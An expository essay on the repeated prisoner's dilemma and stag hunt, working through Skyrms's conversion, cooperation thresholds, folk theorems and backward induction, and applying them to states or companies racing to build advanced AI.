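# Repeated Play, the Shadow of the Future and the Race to Advanced AI

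## The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and repeated play

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it to study why parties who would gain from cooperating often fail to. Writers on AI policy apply it to the race between states, and between companies, to build advanced artificial intelligence. When the same two players play repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last, each can respond to what the other did before, and cooperation can become stable, though it is not guaranteed.

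### The single game

In the usual story, police hold two suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent is cooperation, since it helps the accomplice, and confessing is defection.

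A player who defects while the other cooperates gets what game theorists call the temptation payoff (T), and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff (S). Two cooperators each get the reward (R), and two defectors each get the punishment (P). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, uses 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these payoffs. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff.

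| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 (reward) | 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | 3 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 3. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 and defecting brings 1. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, because it brings 1 more whatever the other player does. A player's beliefs about what the other will do don't change this. If the other cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1, from defecting, which is 1 more for every value of q. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a player can reason this way without knowing the other's payoffs. Two players who do so get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

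Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0, whereas under mutual cooperation either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can be worse for everyone than another outcome, as it is here.

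The payoffs stand for whatever the players care about, which need not be selfish gain. Two governments that care only about the safety of their own citizens can end up in a prisoner's dilemma as easily as two thieves. In a single game, only the order of the four numbers matters. Their sizes also matter once the game involves probabilities or later rounds. For repeated play, theorists often add the condition 2R > T + S, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) do in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. It ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. The numbers above satisfy it, since 4 is more than 3.

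### The stag hunt

The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma but poses a different problem. Its name comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who need one another to catch a deer, though any of them may be tempted to leave and chase a passing hare. In Skyrms's version, a hunter who hunts hare gets a payoff of 3 no matter what the other does. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

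| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Here neither move dominates. Stag is the best reply to stag (4 against 3) and hare is the best reply to hare (3 against 0), so the game has two Nash equilibria. Both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag, but doubt about each other may keep them from it. If q is now the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only when q is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets q at one half, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare and hunts hare. Game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium because hare is the better choice against an opponent thought equally likely to hunt either. Which equilibrium is risk-dominant depends on the numbers.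 If a hare were worth only 1, stag would be the better choice whenever q was above one quarter, and stag hunting would be risk-dominant.

The stag hunt is also called the assurance game or the trust game, and these names describe its difficulty well. If each player knew for certain that the other would cooperate, both would hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge would not produce cooperation, because a player sure of the other's cooperation can get 3 by defecting. Cooperation there requires something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable contract, a fine or the prospect of meeting again. Some critics of the prisoner's dilemma as a model of social life contend that a cooperation problem has no solution if cooperation is never an equilibrium, and that the stag hunt better fits situations in which cooperation is hard but possible.

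The name "stag hunt" covers a family of games. Skyrms also uses it for games in which a hare hunter does a little better when the other player hunts stag. The general condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that R is larger than both T and P, and that both of these are larger than S. The problem of trust also grows with the number of players. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that two neighbours may easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt needs everyone, and each of ten other hunters will independently stay at their post with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten stay is about 0.35. That is less than half the probability of 0.75 needed to make the stag worth hunting at the payoffs above.

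### Playing more than once

Researchers studied the prisoner's dilemma as a repeated game from the start. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game with its structure a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. John Nash sent Flood comments on the experiment, in which he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with no fixed end and described a strategy that could sustain cooperation in an open-ended game.

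The stage game is the single game that the players face in each round. After each round, another follows with probability p, the continuation probability. If p stays constant, the game lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, or 2.5 rounds when p is 0.6 and ten rounds when p is 0.9. The players never reach a round that they know is the last. This matters because if both knew that the game would end after round 100, neither would have anything to lose by defecting in that round, so both would defect whatever had happened earlier. Cooperating in round 99 could then not secure cooperation in round 100, so both would defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

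A player values a payoff in the next round less than the same payoff now, because the next round may never come and because people may prefer to have things sooner. The discount factor combines both effects in one number, the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. If a player values a sure payoff one round away 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, and the game continues with probability 2/3, a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, now. A unit two rounds away is worth 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. One unit in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

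A perfectly patient player whose game continues with probability 0.6 after each round would arrive at the same total, as would an impatient player who discounts at 0.6 in a game certain to go on for ever. A constant chance of stopping and a constant rate of impatience affect the total in the same way, a point already present in Nash's comments. This equivalence is useful in the laboratory, where nobody can run an endless game. Experimenters instead use a random draw after each round to decide whether there will be another, and tell the players the odds. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore use "infinitely repeated" and "indefinitely repeated" interchangeably.

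A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan for what to do in each round, given everything that has happened so far. The simplest strategy, "always defect", ignores the past. Skyrms calls it the Foole, after a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who holds that it is reasonable to break a covenant when doing so is to one's advantage. Hobbes replied that the Foole forgets the future, since nobody who knows what he is will deal with him again. The trigger strategy, which many authors call "grim" or "grim trigger", applies that reply as a rule. A player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Tit-for-tat is milder, as it begins with cooperation and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round.

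The trigger strategy and tit-for-tat produce identical play until somebody defects. If a player defects only in round three, a tit-for-tat opponent defects in round four and cooperates again in round five. The defector gets 3 in round three and 0 in round four, instead of the 2 per round that steady cooperation would have brought. An opponent with a trigger strategy never cooperates again, so the defector can get at most 1 per round from round four onwards.

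The shadow of the future is the usual name for the weight that later rounds have in a player's choice now. Later rounds hardly matter when the discount factor is near zero, so the game is much like a single round, but they make up almost everything at stake when it is near one. As the discount factor rises between these extremes, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players choose either the trigger strategy or always defect becomes a stag hunt.

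### The race to advanced AI

The players in models of an AI race are usually two states, though they can equally be two companies. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give each of two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a starker choice between pausing and racing to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Informed by surveys of AI researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Cooperating in an AI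 race therefore means keeping to a safer pace or, at its strictest, pausing entirely, while defecting means accelerating at the expense of safety.

On that reading, the 3 in the matrix stands for pulling ahead of a rival who held back, and the 0 for being that rival. The 2 stands for an even race at a safer pace, and the 1 for an even race at a more dangerous pace. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and people who study the AI race disagree about whether its payoffs come in this order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that the temptation to break any agreement would therefore be too strong. In contrast, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that winning alone may be worth less than mutual restraint if whoever accelerates may lose control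 of the result and the catastrophe would fall on both sides.

The common matrix shows how that could happen. Suppose that acceleration by either side endangers both, and that each side values the danger at a loss of 1.5. The temptation payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, the punishment from 1 to −0.5 and the sucker's payoff from 0 to −1.5, while the reward for mutual restraint stays at 2. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and acceleration is still the best reply to acceleration, so the game is a stag hunt even when it is played only once. Any shared loss greater than 1 has this effect. A race to advanced AI can therefore become an assurance problem through either repetition or a shared risk of catastrophe, and an objection to one route may not apply to the other.

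The most serious objection to relying on repeated play to sustain cooperation is that one side might gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large and lasting that the other side can no longer punish it. In an AI race, a side would ordinarily punish a defector by speeding up too, so that the defector loses the benefit of its rival's restraint, but a side with a decisive lead no longer needs that restraint.

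In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a narrower concept, decisive military advantage, and set two conditions for it. The new technology must bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and it must undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet both conditions, but argue that racing to build it would still be a mistake. A decisive lead in the broader sense need not involve weapons. One company could hold such a lead over another if the company behind could no longer make the leader regret accelerating. Forecasters disagree about whether AI would give anyone a decisive lead.

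A related difficulty, which Abraham and colleagues point to, is that AGI arrives only once and its arrival ends the repeated game. In the laboratory, players earn nothing more once the random draw stops a game, which is why the chance of stopping can stand in for impatience. In an AI race, the largest payoff may come when the game stops, and its size may depend on who was ahead. A high chance that the game will soon end would then both shrink the value of future cooperation and give each side a reason to be in front when it ends.

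The first question is how repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma, and how much the players must expect of the future and of each other for it to do so. The second is whether the prospect of a decisive lead undoes that change.

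## Theory: how repetition produces a stag hunt

### The experiment of 1950 and Nash's comment

Flood and Dresher's two colleagues played for pennies, with payoffs that favoured player B. If both cooperated, player A won half a cent and B won one cent. If both defected, A got nothing and B got half a cent. If only one defected, the defector won one cent if A or two cents if B, and the cooperator lost a cent. Defecting was the dominant move for both players, so a single round was a prisoner's dilemma. Over a hundred rounds, mutual cooperation would have earned A 50 cents and B a dollar, while mutual defection would have earned A nothing and B 50 cents.

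Both players cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14, as Skyrms recounts in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life* (2022). In the other 26, one player defected while the other cooperated. Flood took this as evidence against the theory, and doubted that the Nash equilibrium was "in any realistic sense the correct solution".

Nash objected that Flood's experiment was one large game of many moves, in which each player could react to the other, rather than a hundred separate tests. Strictly speaking, the equilibrium of that large game was still defection throughout. But Nash also described a pair of trigger strategies that he called "very nearly at equilibrium" even with a fixed end. Against an opponent using such a strategy, the best plan in a game of exactly 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round. Over the whole session, that would have earned A only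 half a cent more than cooperating throughout, and B only one cent more.

Nash doubted that anyone could reason back from the hundredth round to the first. He expected players to cooperate for most of the game, with a few test defections and "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". He added that in a game with "an indeterminate stop point", the two trigger strategies are an equilibrium outright, because no player can identify a last round in which defection would go unpunished.

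### Skyrms's conversion

Skyrms turns Nash's remark into a table. Suppose that the players have only two strategies, the trigger strategy and always defect, and that after each round the game continues with probability 0.6. Suppose also that they are perfectly patient, so that the discount factor is simply p. Once both players have chosen a strategy, everything that happens afterwards follows from those two choices, and one can add up what each player expects to get over the whole game. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the common matrix, the sums are these:

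- Two trigger players cooperate in every round, and each gets 2 + 2(0.6) + 2(0.36) + … = 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5.
- Two players who always defect get 1 in every round, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 each.
- A player who always defects against a trigger player gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 3 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 3 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 4.5.
- The trigger player in that pairing gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 0 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5.

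| | Other plays trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Always defecting is no longer a dominant strategy. The best reply to a trigger player is to play trigger (a payoff of 5 rather than 4.5), and the best reply to a player who always defects is to always defect (2.5 rather than 1.5). Each pair of matching strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and both players prefer the cooperative one, so the game is a stag hunt.

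Cooperating with a trigger player earns half a point more, on average, than defecting. Defecting in the first round gains 1 point but loses 1 in every later round, because the players then get 1 each instead of 2. With p at 0.6, there are 1.5 later rounds on average, so defection gains 1 and loses 1.5.

Skyrms offers this table as an exact version of Hobbes's reply to the Foole, and of a similar remark by Hume, who would do a stranger a service expecting one in return. The table shows that the reply can persuade only a Foole who believes that other people are not Fooles. A player who compares the worst payoff from each strategy, 1.5 against 2.5, defects. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the players' difficulty into the stag hunt's problem of trust.

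### The threshold for cooperation

The same comparison works for any prisoner's dilemma. Let δ be the discount factor. Against a trigger player, cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting from the start is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is a best reply if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

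For the common matrix, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5. The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is how far the defector's payoff falls when the other player stops cooperating. A larger temptation payoff raises the threshold. If it were 3.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would be 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and Skyrms's players would only just meet it.

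In a lopsided game the threshold differs from player to player. At Flood and Dresher's payoffs it is 0.5 for A and two thirds for B, who could gain a cent by defecting but would lose half a cent in each later round. Trigger strategies are an equilibrium only if neither player wants to defect, so an open-ended version of the game would have needed a discount factor of at least two thirds to sustain them.

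Impatience can also push the discount factor below the level that cooperation requires. Suppose the game continues with probability 0.6, but the players value a sure payoff in the next round only 0.8 times as much as the same payoff now. The discount factor is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium at the common payoffs.

This calculation also covers a player who cooperates for a while and defects later, because p is constant. A player in round seven of an unbroken run of cooperation has the same expectations as a player in round one, so if defecting isn't worthwhile at the start, it isn't worthwhile later either. A defector also can't gain by going back to cooperation, since a trigger player will never cooperate again.

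Dal Bó and Fréchette note that the trigger strategy imposes the harshest punishment available in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. So below the threshold, where the trigger strategy cannot keep two players cooperating in every round, no other strategy can. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma whose threshold is also one half. Below it, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. At one half, many other equilibria appear all at once.

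### Trust and the minimum belief

Above the threshold, cooperation is a best reply to a player who uses the trigger strategy, but neither player knows in advance whether the other will use it. Let q be the probability that the other player uses the trigger strategy, and 1 − q the probability that the other always defects.

A trigger player who meets a defector loses 1 point by opening with cooperation, no matter how long the game lasts. The trigger player gets 0 in the first round, where defecting would have brought 1, and both choices bring 1 in every later round. Against another trigger player, cooperating brings 2/(1 − p) and defecting brings 3 + p/(1 − p), so cooperating gains (2p − 1)/(1 − p). This gain is the half-point already found at p = 0.6, and 8 points at p = 0.9.

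Starting with cooperation pays if the gain, weighted by q, is at least as large as the loss, weighted by 1 − q:

q(2p − 1)/(1 − p) ≥ 1 − q, which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is the minimum probability that a player must assign to the other reciprocating for cooperation to be worthwhile. At p = 0.6 it is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. A player who thinks the other has a 50% chance of reciprocating should therefore defect, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and both would prefer it.

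Cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice at even odds, if the minimum belief, (1 − p)/p, is at most one half. This requires p to be at least two thirds. The table shows the results for five values of p.

| p | Average number of rounds | Trigger against trigger | Defect against trigger | Trigger against defect | Defect against defect | Minimum belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
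| 0.4 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | None is enough | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Cooperation is only just an equilibrium |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | Stag hunt; defection risk-dominant |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | Stag hunt; the two strategies tie |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0.11 | Stag hunt; cooperation risk-dominant |

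At p = 0.5, a player would have to be certain that the other would reciprocate, and even then would gain nothing by cooperating. At p = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of reciprocation is enough. A player who opens with cooperation loses 1 if the other defects, and a longer game increases the gain from reciprocation without increasing that loss.

Dal Bó and Fréchette generalize the minimum belief to any payoffs and call it the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. It is the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S) divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from cooperating with a trigger player. Unlike the threshold for equilibrium, it depends on the sucker's payoff, S. If S were −2 instead of 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium from p = 0.5 upwards, since two players who cooperate never get the sucker's payoff. But the loss from cooperating with a defector would rise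 from 1 to 3. At p = 0.6, the minimum belief would rise from 0.67 to 0.86, and cooperation would not be risk-dominant until p reached 0.8. In an AI race, the worse it is to have held back while a rival accelerated, the more confident each side must be in the other's restraint before holding back itself, even if both expect to go on dealing with each other for as long as before.

The term "basin of attraction" comes from applying the same number to a population. Suppose the members of a large population meet at random to play the repeated game, and whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. Skyrms uses this kind of model for the stag hunt in general. At p = 0.6, if half the population plays trigger, a trigger player averages 3.25 and a defector 3.5, so defection spreads until nobody cooperates. Cooperation spreads only if trigger players start as more than two thirds of the population,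 so an individual's minimum belief is also the population's tipping point. A population of defectors cannot get past that point by small steps, because a few trigger players who arrive among them will earn less than the defectors do.

### What the folk theorems prove

The trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is one case of the folk theorem, the far more general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a great variety of outcomes in a repeated game. According to Skyrms, it got its name because game theorists all knew it but for a while no one bothered to write it out. Its several versions differ in which outcomes they cover and which punishment they use.

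In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) considered outcomes that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. He proved that for each such outcome, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players get it on average, provided they discount the future little enough. The players punish any deviation by immediately switching to the stage-game equilibrium for good. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so the punishment is the same as in the trigger strategy.

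Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibrium in the repeated game, which leaves open whether players would carry out the punishment when the time came. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies also meet a stricter standard, subgame perfection. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if they remain best replies to each other after any sequence of moves, including sequences the strategies would never produce. Permanent mutual defection meets this standard because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too. The threat is therefore credible, even if both players would regret carrying it out.

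Skyrms notes that Friedman's argument also applies when the stage game changes from round to round, provided that the punishment still outweighs every temptation. This condition would fail if a single round offered a prize too big for any later punishment to offset.

Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to outcomes that are worse for the players than any stage-game equilibrium. Their lower bound is the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, since a player can always get at least 1 by defecting and can get no more if the opponent defects. Both theorems therefore cover the same average payoffs in that game, which are all feasible combinations in which each player gets more than 1. In other games the minimax payoff can be lower than any stage-game equilibrium payoff, and Fudenberg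 and Maskin's theorem then covers more combinations.

Threatening to hold a deviator to the minimax payoff can sustain more outcomes, but carrying out the threat can hurt the punisher. In one of their examples, the deviator gets 0 in each round of punishment and the punisher gets −2. The punisher will accept that loss only if refusing would bring a still longer punishment, which someone else must have a reason to carry out, and so on without end. If players discount the future, the threats cannot keep growing, because distant rounds count for too little.

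For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this regress by making the punishment mutual and temporary. After any deviation, both players use their minimax strategies against each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original path. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts over. They proved that for any pair of feasible payoffs above the minimax level, these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when the discount factor is close enough to one.

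In the prisoner's dilemma this amounts to a trigger strategy that eventually forgives. With the common payoffs, a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round of punishment. If p is 0.6, the loss from two rounds is worth 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 now, slightly too little to deter defection, but a third round adds 0.216 and brings the total above 1. If p is 0.9, the loss from two rounds is worth 1.71, which is enough. A single round is never enough, because a loss of 1 in the next round is always worth less than a gain of 1 in this one. Permanent punishment works from p = 0.5 upwards, whereas punishment for two rounds works only from about 0.62. Players who want to be able to resume cooperation after a defection therefore need a somewhat longer shadow of the future.

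With three or more players, there may be no set of moves that punishes everyone as severely as possible at once. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the others punish only the deviator, for long enough to wipe out the gain, and then reward the punishers with a slightly higher average payoff than they would otherwise get. This requires that players' payoffs can vary separately. The theorem fails in their example of three players who always receive identical payoffs, because nobody can reward a punisher without also rewarding the deviator.

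All of these theorems have the form "if the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which …". They show that cooperation is possible but don't predict it. Defection in every round is an equilibrium at every discount factor, and so are many lopsided arrangements when the players are patient enough. For example, two very patient players could repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and only one cooperates in the third. The exploited player would average 4/3 per round and the other 7/3. Since permanent defection would give only 1 per round, the exploited player does better to go along than to set it off. Even players who trust each other may therefore disagree about which cooperative arrangement to adopt, as the essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out.

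The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Greater patience makes behaviour harder to predict, because it adds cooperative equilibria without removing the uncooperative one. Skyrms calls Nash's account a "how possibly" explanation of cooperation, and the phrase also fits the later theorems. Economists have nevertheless often assumed that players will settle on a cooperative equilibrium whenever one exists. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that laboratory evidence contradicts this assumption.

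### More than two strategies

Skyrms's table has two rows because he allowed only two strategies. The full repeated game has infinitely many, so one might object that the stag hunt appears only because he left out the rest.

Part of the result holds without the restriction. Against a trigger player, a player either cooperates in every round or defects at some point, after which it is best to keep defecting. At p = 0.6, defecting at any point does no better than steady cooperation, so two trigger players remain in equilibrium whatever other strategies are available. Against someone who always defects, each act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 and doesn't change the opponent's behavior, so mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The game therefore still has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the threshold is still 0.5.

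Adding tit-for-tat changes the table very little. Like a trigger player, a tit-for-tat player gets 5 against a trigger player or another tit-for-tat player and 1.5 against someone who always defects. A player who always defects gets 4.5 against either trigger or tit-for-tat. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if a player believes the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator of either kind is at least two thirds. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that always defect, trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of what people do in experiments.

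Tit-for-tat is a less secure foundation in one respect. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium at these payoffs when p is at least 0.5, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the strategy is not in general subgame perfect. Suppose one player defects once by mistake. If the other retaliates, as the strategy requires, the two will take turns exploiting each other, and at p = 0.6 the retaliator can expect 3/(1 − 0.36), or about 4.69. Ignoring the defection would restore mutual cooperation and be worth 5. A player who understands this may doubt that the other will retaliate at all.

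Adding people who cooperate unconditionally raises the minimum belief needed to sustain conditional cooperation. At p = 0.6, a defector can take 3 from such a person in every round, for a total of 7.5, whereas a trigger player gets only 5. If a is the probability of meeting an unconditional cooperator, the probability of meeting a trigger player must be at least 2/3 + a for the trigger strategy to do as well as always defecting. When a is 0.1, this minimum rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

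Other strategies make it more attractive to open with cooperation if the opponent might be using them. One is a suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, always defecting yields 2.5 at p = 0.6, while the trigger strategy yields 2.7 and ordinary tit-for-tat about 2.8. The two-thirds figure and the claim that defection is risk-dominant at p = 0.6 therefore depend on which opponents are considered possible. The stag hunt is best treated as a simplified model of the repeated game that accurately describes two of its equilibria and omits the others.

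The stage game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because in any one round a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition changes the value of a whole plan of play but not the payoffs within a round. A single round of a stag hunt differs from one of a prisoner's dilemma when the players move in turn. In a stag hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, one hunter can set out after the stag, and the other then does best to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who has seen the other cooperate does best to defect and get 3.

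A stag hunt that comes from repetition therefore lasts only while further rounds remain likely enough. Suppose that two trigger players have cooperated for years at p = 0.6, and then learn that the probability of each further round has fallen to 0.3. Continued cooperation is now worth about 2.86 to each and defection about 3.43, regardless of their record of cooperation. A stag hunt that comes from a shared risk of catastrophe is sturdier in this respect, since it doesn't depend on later rounds.

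## Theory: what conditional cooperation requires

The trigger players in Skyrms's table play under conditions that favor cooperation. They never reach a round that they know is the last, they see every defection before the next round begins, and each faces a single opponent who has only one cooperative arrangement in mind. Cooperation gets harder when any of these conditions fails, though sometimes by less than one would expect.

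### A known last round

When both players know which round will be the last, each expects the other to defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument is called backward induction. Defection is a dominant strategy in a single round, but Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that constant defection is not dominant in the repeated game. Against a trigger player in a game of 100 rounds, cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting earns 201 points at the common payoffs, while defecting throughout earns 102. The argument therefore depends on each player's confidence that the other will follow the same reasoning through a hundred steps.

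Cooperation can unravel even when players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose a game is equally likely to last any number of rounds from one to ten. In round one the players expect 4.5 more rounds on average, three times as many as in Skyrms's game with p at 0.6. But they would defect in round ten, knowing it is the last, so they defect in round nine, and cooperation unravels as before. A constant chance of ending avoids this, because the expected number of remaining rounds never shrinks. Rasmusen adds that the chance of ending can vary from round to round, provided it never becomes too large. At the common payoffs, a chance of one half or less in every round is low enough, because a player who defects then always faces at least one more round of punishment on average.

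*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is not *common knowledge*, even if the players always know the number to within one and almost always know it exactly. The number is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Other replies to backward induction assume that players know exactly when the game will end. In 1986 the economist Roy Radner gave a precise meaning to Nash's phrase "very nearly at equilibrium" by requiring only that each player's strategy earn almost as much as the best reply. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, explain why this looser standard favours cooperation. Suppose each player plans to cooperate up to some round and then defect, or to defect sooner if the other does. At the common payoffs, a player who plans to wait until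 the last round can lose at most 2 points compared with perfect timing, or 0.02 points a round over 100 rounds. One point is lost by failing to defect just before the other player did, and one by cooperating when the other defected. A player who defects immediately against someone who would have cooperated for 99 rounds loses 98 points.

Defecting in the last round brings 3 points instead of 2, a gain that is trivial over the whole game but not in that round. Radner also considered a version that measures the gain over the remaining rounds, in which players cooperate until the end is near. If they ignore gains of up to 0.1 points per remaining round, they can cooperate while at least ten rounds remain. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) proposes a standard that is stricter than Radner's because it judges each choice at the moment of deviation.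 Skyrms worries that, in practice, people differ in how large a gain they will overlook.

Abraham Neyman limited the players' strategies instead. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), players still maximize their payoffs exactly, but only with strategies below some level of complexity, measured by the size of the smallest automaton that can carry out each one. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states, chooses its move according to its current state, and changes state in response to the other player's move. Tit-for-tat needs only two states. Playing tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and then defecting needs far more, because the automaton has to count the rounds.

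Even a loose limit on complexity can make cooperation possible. Neyman shows in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that, for any whole number k, a long enough game of T rounds has an equilibrium with payoffs within 1/k of those from full cooperation, provided that the maximum number of states allowed for each player's automaton is between T^(1/k) and T^k. But if this limit grows exponentially with T at a fast enough rate, it has no effect and backward induction applies again.

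Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, change what the players believe about each other. Suppose the column player thinks there is a small chance that the row player can only play tit-for-tat. If row is an ordinary, self-interested player, defecting would reveal this and both would then defect for the rest of the game, so row does better to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. By cooperating until row defects, column risks only 1 point, and gains 1 point in every remaining round if row is a tit-for-tat player. With a 10 percent chance of that and 50 rounds left, cooperating until row defects is worth at least 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 points more to column than permanent mutual defection.

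Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the column player's doubt but not on the length of the game. At the common payoffs, and in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on, their formula rules out defection while more than 83 rounds remain if the doubt is 10 percent, and while more than 803 remain if it is 1 percent. A game of 1,000 rounds would therefore contain over 900 rounds of cooperation if the doubt is 10 percent, but perhaps fewer than 200 if it is 1 percent. These limits are loose, and in one of their examples they expect defection only in the last round.

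Indirect doubt can also sustain cooperation. Column may know that row is self-interested, but if row is unsure whether column knows this, row will keep pretending otherwise and column will go along with it. However, if each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, long cooperation is possible but not assured. If only one of them has that suspicion, both defect throughout.

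Rasmusen considers doubt about the other player the most successful answer to backward induction. As with Radner's answer, players still defect near the end, so it helps most when the end is far away.

### Slow detection

The distance to the end matters less if players can react quickly. In Friedman and Oprea's analysis, when a fixed period allows eight moves, a player who waits too long loses up to 0.25 points a round at the common payoffs. If the same period allows 60 moves, the loss falls to 0.03. They also describe a 1989 model by Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe in which players can react at any instant. Repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, leaves full cooperation as the only outcome, even though the game has a known end.

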